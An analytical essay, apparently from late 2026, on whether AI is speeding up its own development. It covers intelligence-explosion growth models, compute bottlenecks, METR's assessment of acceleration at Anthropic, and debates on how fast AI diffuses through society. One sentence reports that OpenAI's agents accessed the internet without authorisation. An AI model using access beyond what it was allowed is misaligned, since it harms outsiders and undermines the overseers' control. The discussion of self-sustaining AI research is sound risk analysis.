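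Only a limited number of researchers can do useful work at once. Better tools for dividing up the work and combining the results can raise that limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard conclusion holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may produce faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating.

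AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. Researchers have barely studied how much shared blind spots limit teams of AI agents. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of agents the same task, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording when additional agents stop helping.

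The loop could also weaken because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that stage to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other stage too.

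### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity, because any r above 1 eventually produces one, even 1.001. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A. His alternative is:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, the natural logarithm of A. It rises as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A never becomes infinite, because its logarithm grows only exponentially. If A starts at 2.7 and time is in years, A is about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two, 500 million after three, and a 24-digit number after four.

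This equation might apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the population of AI researchers grew. Ord admits that duplicated effort or new ideas becoming harder to find could easily prevent this, so the example alone is little more than a curiosity. Growth of this general kind becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

The earlier equations treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI benefited from every discovery immediately. In practice, researchers usually have to build and train a successor first. The generation time is how long that takes. The table compares two invented cases that both start with A at 1. In the first, each generation takes a year and adds A² to A, which would lead to a singularity if the growth were continuous. In the second, each generation adds only 1 but takes half as long as the one before.

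| Round | Fixed rounds, adding A² | Halving rounds, adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 1: 2 | Year 1: 2 |
| 2 | Year 2: 6 | Year 1.5: 3 |
| 3 | Year 3: 42 | Year 1.75: 4 |
| 4 | Year 4: 1,806 | Year 1.875: 5 |
| 5 | Year 5: about 3.3 million | Year 1.94: 6 |
| 10 | Year 10: a number with 209 digits | Year 1.998: 11 |

If every round takes the same amount of time, A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so A passes any given number before the two years end, even though each round adds only 1. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite and that A grows without limit as the rounds continue. Rounds that last 1 year,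 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on keep getting shorter, but they don't meet the first condition because their total length has no limit.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, imagined a feedback loop in which each round takes half as long as the one before. Digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, with a singularity after four years. He assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work and that no step, such as building a chip factory, has a minimum duration.

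In the halving case in the table, the tenth round would have to take about 17 hours and the twentieth about one minute. If no round can be shorter than a day, A is only about 10 when the halving stops, whereas in the case without a singularity it eventually reaches a number with 209 digits. A mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic or dangerous the growth would be. Ord warns that even progress at a steady ten times the human pace could be dangerously fast.

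He thinks generation time very likely has a lower limit. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while generation times got shorter, settle into a much faster exponential once they reached the limit, and finally level off. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times.

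His results also limit what anyone can infer from a short run of data. Suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential but never reach a singularity. Some measures can even become infinite without much happening. METR's time horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails. If the horizon became infinite, the AI would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still be unable to learn a new job.

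### The compute bottleneck

The derivation of r treats AI labour as the only thing research needs. But researchers also have to test ideas on chips, and the number of chips barely grows during a fast software loop. Runaway growth therefore depends partly on whether more thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily companies can substitute computing power for researchers. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2, and the two are easy to substitute for each other. If companies keep the proportions fixed, σ is 0, and adding more of one is useless without more of the other.

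The dividing line for σ is again 1. In a simple case, labour and computing power start out equally important, and computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour produces about 30 times as much effective research, and a million times as much labour produces about 250,000 times as much. If σ is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour produces slightly less than twice as much effective research, and no amount of labour can produce more than twice as much.

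*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, chips aren't a lasting obstacle, and the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

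They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They checked how each company's computing power per employee changed as wages changed relative to the price of computing power. This gave a σ of 2.58, well above the dividing line.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers can learn what works only from experiments nearly as large as the leading models. In that case, the number of such experiments matters more than the amount of computing power. Better software doesn't help, because it makes the experiments and the leading models cheaper in the same proportion. With the number of large experiments as the input, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without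 extra experiments.

So the same data suggest that a software explosion is possible under one assumption and close to impossible under the other. The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact share doesn't matter if it was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong. The higher estimate also drops to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculate the price of computing power differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

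The bottleneck would be weaker if small experiments could predict what works at full scale. A fixed advantage, such as learning from models a thousandth of the size, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests, each chip would yield a growing number of useful results. Direct evidence on whether extrapolation is improving would probably be more informative than another estimate from wages and chip prices.

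### Whether r = 1 is a tipping point

In dynamical systems, a tipping point usually involves a bifurcation, a value at which a small change in conditions creates or removes a state where the system can settle. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while more and more fertiliser washes in from farms, then turn murky within a season because the clear state no longer exists. Such systems often show hysteresis, meaning that undoing the last small change doesn't restore the old state. To clear the lake, farmers may have to cut the fertiliser far below the level at which the water turned murky.

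By contrast, crossing r = 1 makes little difference at first. With k = 1 and A starting at 1, A reaches 50 after four years if r is 0.99, 55 if r is 1, and 59 if r is 1.01. The three curves behave very differently in the long run, but the singularity in the last case is a hundred years away. The equation also has no hysteresis. If r falls back below 1, percentage growth starts slowing again, although AI keeps the abilities it has gained.

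The equation would have a genuine tipping point if A could also shrink, as in dA/dt = A² − A, where the second term stands for decay. When A is exactly 1, the two terms cancel. If A starts at 0.9, it dwindles towards zero, and if it starts at 1.1, it reaches infinity in about two and a half years. John von Neumann described a similar threshold for machines that build machines, a "critical size" of complexity below which each machine builds a simpler one and above which the process can become explosive (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

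Zhang and colleagues think today's language models are below a comparable threshold. When models revise their own answers without outside feedback, they usually stop improving after a few rounds, and successive models trained on each other's output can get worse. But companies test new models and discard the failures, so their AI probably wouldn't decay. Some loss is still possible, because methods that work on small models may stop working on larger ones.

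A nuclear chain reaction is a closer comparison. Its multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions, a factor of 0.99 leaves about 370 in the hundredth generation, while a factor of 1.01 gives about 2,700. The time between generations determines how fast this happens. At a factor of 1.01, a reaction with ten generations a second grows by about 10% in one second. With ten thousand generations a second, it would in theory grow to about 10^43 times its original size in the same time.

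The strength of the AI loop, about 0.6 on Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, plays a similar role to the multiplication factor. Below 1, a chain reaction with no outside source of neutrons dies out, but AI keeps improving as long as companies add people and chips. Those additions work like an outside source, and the loop amplifies them. Cunningham and colleagues' model implies that a loop with a constant strength of 0.6 would eventually multiply the growth from people and chips by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. At a constant 0.9 the multiple would be 10, so progress could become very fast before the loop could sustain itself.

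Feedback can become runaway growth without any single event marking the change. When Enrico Fermi's team started the Chicago reactor in 1942, they pulled the last control rod out a little at a time. After each step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off at a higher value than before. After the final step, it kept rising. There was no explosion, and only the instruments showed the change.

AI could cross the threshold less gradually. If people still did one essential part of the research and a new system took it over, a single release might move the loop from well below 1 to well above it. A series of ordinary improvements could have the same effect. The measurements are also much worse than Fermi's. Companies publish almost nothing about how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to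 release those figures, because without them outsiders can't tell a loop of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

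## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Equations can show what a feedback loop would do at a given strength, but companies keep private most of the measurements needed to determine its actual strength. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment by researchers who spent eleven weeks studying such measurements at Anthropic. It is the best public evidence so far on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress (threshold b). It also bears on whether AI research can run without people (c) and whether the acceleration sustains itself (d).

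### What METR measured

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees on the work and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training methods had become, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models because it did not ask to run them itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

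The main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by dating them from the day most Anthropic employees could start using them. This matters because, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of its newest models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October and had not released them.

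METR's main estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. Other ways of calculating the acceleration gave different estimates.

| Acceleration factor | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same index with other analysis choices |
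| 1.4 | Models from all developers included |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgement of what would not surprise it |

Brinsa notes that the 95% interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. The assumption about how difficulty is distributed among tasks matters more now that Anthropic's models pass most of the available tests. If a model's failure rate on a benchmark falls from 4% to 2%, it gets only two more tasks in a hundred right but halves its failures, and whether the index counts that as a small or large improvement depends on the assumed distribution. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

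METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would mean some of the apparent progress since then isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison than it is.

### Whether the rate changed

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading harder to believe, because they continued the faster trend after the jump. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they are also the reason METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

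There could still have been both a jump and a smaller change in rate. Two days after METR's report, LessWrong forum user dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). A jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. On this reading, Anthropic did speed up, but part of the past year's gain came from a jump that may not recur. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and took them to be versions of the same pretrained networks. If so, the newest data points are less independent than they look. The post is anonymous, but anyone can compare it with METR's chart, and 1.63 is well within METR's own range.

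Another difficulty is METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly in its early years, which would make the later increase look too large. But the period wasn't slow for the industry, since Epoch AI found that progress in public models had already sped up by 90% in April 2024. AI was also already helping people during the baseline period. In a May 2026 survey, respondents estimated in retrospect that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 (METR, 2026). If researchers at Anthropic had similar help, progress without any AI would have been slower than the baseline, and METR's comparison would understate AI's full effect.

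The index also covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate progress on other tasks. But according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, and weaker evidence that it doubled.

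### Why METR credits AI

METR argued partly by elimination. A company can speed up its progress by training models with more computing power, by having people find better methods faster, or by having AI help find them. METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's contribution had since grown and accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its guess was about 80%, which it called very uncertain.

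AI could plausibly speed up research by making experiments quicker to program. In an interview, one researcher told METR that programming a new idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that people now test far more ideas with AI's help. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

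An argument by elimination is weaker if it leaves out a plausible alternative. Even if training compute didn't grow faster, researchers could have received more computing power for experiments, which would also have helped them find better methods. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have helped rule out this explanation, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR saw a good deal of other information about computing power, so it may have had good private reasons to dismiss this explanation.

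The 80% estimate also means that AI had probably not doubled the pace by itself. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.6. For AI alone to double the pace at the same 80% share, overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is near the top of METR's range.

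Outsiders can't properly assess the attribution, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a lot of it. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages. The public version omits key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods had improved, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra writes that METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration were also redacted. Even the full evidence might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

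Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat published. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, and it also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its own policy.

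For now, the public has to treat METR's conclusion largely as expert testimony. That testimony is more credible because the experts seem to have changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and METR wrote that one would be surprising because progress depends heavily on computing power and ideas get harder to find. But METR needs companies to keep granting it access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and later declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to welcome the news that it was improving its products twice as fast.

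### Anthropic's own threshold

In its safety policy, as revised in July 2026, Anthropic calls its version of threshold (b) "dramatic acceleration". The company needs only to expect a doubled pace of progress and to find automation a plausible cause; it doesn't need proof. AI need not have caused the whole doubling, so a company could cross the threshold even if AI alone had made progress only 1.6 times as fast.

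In May, METR (2026) criticised how Anthropic had assessed this risk in its February risk report, which relied partly on a survey asking employees what the company's models could do. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the level of risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that a catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely with the models of the time, but it based this judgement on other evidence.

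In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

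Anthropic was less definite in the unpublished version of the report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

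The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. Anthropic's public sentence may have accurately reported its best guess, but it made the threshold sound further away than the private version did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold".

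Anthropic's published position then moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in its late-September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and that the estimate of 1.7 came with Haiku 5.5. By early November, its share-offering documents contained the phrase "may imminently meet". Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believed.

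Cotra is probably right that Anthropic has already met the threshold, if METR's baseline fairly measures the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes it at least reasonable to expect a doubling, and METR considers AI the main cause. Someone who thinks the threshold should require strong evidence could disagree, but the warning would then come only after the company had been progressing twice as fast for some time.

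### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra then estimated, in three steps, that AI would have to make researchers roughly ten times faster to double the overall pace of progress.

The first step separates better methods from additional computing power. Suppose each used to contribute 10 points of progress a year, for a total of 20. To reach 40 points while computing power still contributes 10, better methods must contribute 30, three times as much as before. If methods had originally contributed two-thirds of the progress, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

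The second step accounts for experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. Because the speed-up doesn't add computing power, research output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour.

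The third step accounts for easy ideas running out sooner while hiring continues at about its old rate, so that AI has to make up the difference. Progress at Anthropic had been faster for several months, so Cotra raised her estimate from between 4 and 9 to about 10. She says a substantially higher or lower number is plausible.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain in this sense to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, everyone inside would have had more than two years to think, read and program. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate.

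The result depends heavily on the second step. The table shows how much labour would have to increase under different assumptions about its importance relative to experiments.

| Weight of labour in research | If methods improve 2 times as fast | If methods improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times the labour | 5.2 times |
| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
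| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |

The figure of about ten also depends on METR's estimate of the overall pace. If computing power and better methods used to contribute equally, an acceleration of 1.3 would require 2.6 times the labour, and an acceleration of 3 would require 25 times, before the third step adds anything. Neither acceleration would have surprised METR. About ten is a reasonable central figure, but the evidence doesn't exclude three or thirty.

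The calculation may still be informative about the compute bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research output, so AI labour alone could not have made methods improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about both the pace of improvement and its cause, then either researchers can replace experiments with thinking more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic also found more computing power for its experiments.

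### What the staff reports are worth

Cotra says her estimate matches what Anthropic's employees report surprisingly well. In October, those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. But they gave these answers by clicking on emoji in informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

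METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and individual productivity gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company. An employee who used to spend a day setting up an experiment may now do it in forty minutes but wait as long as before for the result. Since Cotra's method could easily give 3 or 30, the agreement between 10 and 12 is also less impressive than it looks.

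People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed on some of the tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial doesn't show AI's effect today, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. In METR's survey from May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate was that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question.

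A more careful question might get better answers. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and proposed asking whether Anthropic would give up all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, without getting tired. This question covers meetings, reading and thinking as well as programming. The post considered a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped Cotra with her calculation, had expected AI to make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

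Counting code avoids relying on self-reports but requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher achieves. He assumed that a line of code is still as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful, since AI can easily produce long programs. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The data also cover a period before the October polls, so they neither confirm nor refute a tenfold gain.

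AI now probably makes Anthropic's researchers at least twice as productive, because a smaller gain could hardly explain most of the acceleration METR found. Whether the gain is threefold, tenfold or more is much less certain.

### How much research AI does by itself

AI speeds up development at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. According to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

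The laboratories' own measures also show people in charge. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, but people supervised that work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. Even if AI did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the whole process would still take 74% as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help substantially with the work that people lead, which fits what METR heard in its interviews.

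OpenAI's automated "research intern" also works under human direction. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. That figure excludes tasks the agents failed even with help.

Such measures may not show far in advance when people will become unnecessary. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the last tasks to be automated could be the hardest, such as choosing which research questions matter. If people still had to do 5% of the work at their old speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast, however quickly AI did the other 95%.

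### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in methods, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It also said its main estimate might be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. But METR was not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, because that view had changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't judge this assessment because Anthropic redacted the details.

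The two most detailed sceptical analyses are from September, before METR's report. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop had about 60% of the strength needed to sustain itself. METR's result doesn't contradict that estimate. In their model, a loop with a constant strength of 0.5 would eventually double the growth that comes from people and chips, and progress would then stay at that pace. A doubled pace is therefore roughly what a strong but not self-sustaining loop would produce.

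Cotra's tenfold estimate allows a rough check of their figure. Their 60% compares a research productivity gain of about 9% per point on the capabilities index with the 15% that a self-sustaining loop would need. dprkay puts METR's recent trend at 29 points a year. If AI provided no help a year ago and a tenfold gain now, productivity rose by about 8% per point, assuming a point means the same on both indexes. If AI had already doubled productivity a year ago, the figure is about 6%. Neither exceeds the original 9%, so even a tenfold gain wouldn't by itself show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

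The conclusion still depends on the 15% threshold. With the faster estimate of algorithmic progress that they also cite, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is between the two figures in this rough check. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic progress, which might have helped to choose between the thresholds, but Anthropic redacted its estimates.

Ramez Naam objected in September that OpenAI's published results showed little progress on real research tasks, even as its models' scores on other tests rose. That would be surprising if each generation were becoming much better at research. Naam's argument and METR's finding are easier to reconcile if AI helps mainly by programming faster for people who choose the research questions. Naam's data also came from before METR's assessment and from a different company, since the assessment included models that Anthropic finished training in September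 and October. Flat results on research tasks for those models would be much stronger evidence against a runaway loop.

Cotra expects the gains to compound by default, because a more capable AI should speed up researchers further. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that nobody should have been surprised by METR's findings, since people inside the companies had been warning about this for some time. Those insiders have seen private evidence, so their warnings deserve some weight. But neither argument shows that each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

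Public declarations that a singularity has begun add little evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The continuous exponential that Altman described in July doesn't require AI to sustain its own acceleration, and Musk's announcement in November was about AI's capabilities, not the speed of that feedback loop.

### Which thresholds AI has crossed

**Threshold (b)** is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has probably crossed the version in its own policy, which requires only that the pace has doubled and that automation is a plausible cause. METR's central figures imply that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so AI by itself has probably not yet doubled the pace there, although the uncertainty is large enough that it could have. Nobody has published comparable evidence for the industry as a whole.

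METR and Anthropic both say that AI at Anthropic has not crossed **threshold (c), AI research done without people**. OpenAI also describes its research intern as working with people in charge. AI could get close to this threshold quickly, but people still direct some of the research, including the part that is hardest to measure.

Nobody has shown that AI has crossed **threshold (d), acceleration that sustains itself**. A faster but steady pace would explain the public data about as well. The best estimates of the feedback loop's strength fall on both sides of the level it needs to sustain itself, depending on how fast algorithms are improving. The loop was probably not yet self-sustaining in late 2026, but that is far from certain.

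## From a laboratory breakthrough to a changed society

Step 5 is the claim that society would change quickly once AI crosses the threshold. That depends partly on how soon people outside the laboratory use its products, and there is already some evidence on this from companies, programmers and doctors.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case against step 5 is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, laws and habits to change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades.

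They give several reasons why the later stages are slow. People need to test a product in real conditions when its mistakes could be dangerous. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did very well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Prospect notes in its account of the argument that self-driving cars took longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations.

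Organisations also take time to change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison for AI, since it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers. But he would give equal weight to the productivity boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s. That boom ended disappointingly early, so a long delay doesn't guarantee a large payoff.

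In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics that their view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Many of the obstacles to AI changing society lie outside the technology, so a better AI design can't remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

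Their main complaint about claims of rapid adoption is that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI gave users access to reasoning models, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. A majority of American doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides similarly report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

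These figures are now one to three years old and describe much weaker systems than today's. The reply's more lasting claim is that outside limits would hold even if AI improved itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure of this than their main text suggests. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

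### Why this time could be faster

Electricity needed wires and motors in every building, but a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day because they already have the phones and computers to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, since people still have to learn what the model is good for and rearrange their work.

A sufficiently capable AI could do much of that rearranging itself, which an electric motor could not. It could study a firm's records, write the software that connects it to the firm's systems, and teach the staff. If it could work through e-mail and ordinary office programs, as a remote employee does, the firm might not need to rearrange much. New firms built around AI could also take customers from old ones that were slow to change. This argument is good where the obstacle is a lack of skill or effort,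 but weaker where the obstacle is permission or trust, because a hospital, for example, can't let an AI certify its own safety.

AI can affect people who haven't adopted it. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its patient records to a criminal who uses one. OpenAI's agents accessed the internet without authorisation, and without any outsider having adopted them. Curing a disease takes the cooperation of thousands of people, while breaking into a computer may take only one person or program. So slow diffusion could delay the benefits of AI much more than the harms.

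Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb unforeseen harms. But in computer security, resilience depends on diffusion. If attackers use a new model this week and a town's water company takes two years to approve the same model for defence, the delay makes the town less safe. The LessWrong version of *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that a country must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

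*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post by oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It objects that the effects may be gradual only "at first", so a slow start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. That is logically correct, but a slow start is still some evidence about the obstacles, and anyone who expects them to give way later should explain which ones will and why.

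The two sides also disagree about where progress happens. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In the normal-technology account, research and real-world use advance each other, so slow adoption would also slow invention. Recent progress in mathematics and programming favours *AI 2027*, but researchers would learn far less about nursing or management if they stayed in the laboratory.

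### What surveys and code show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all businesses. The survey measures how many firms use AI, but it is a poor measure of how much they use it. A bakery that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has handed most of its customer service to AI agents.

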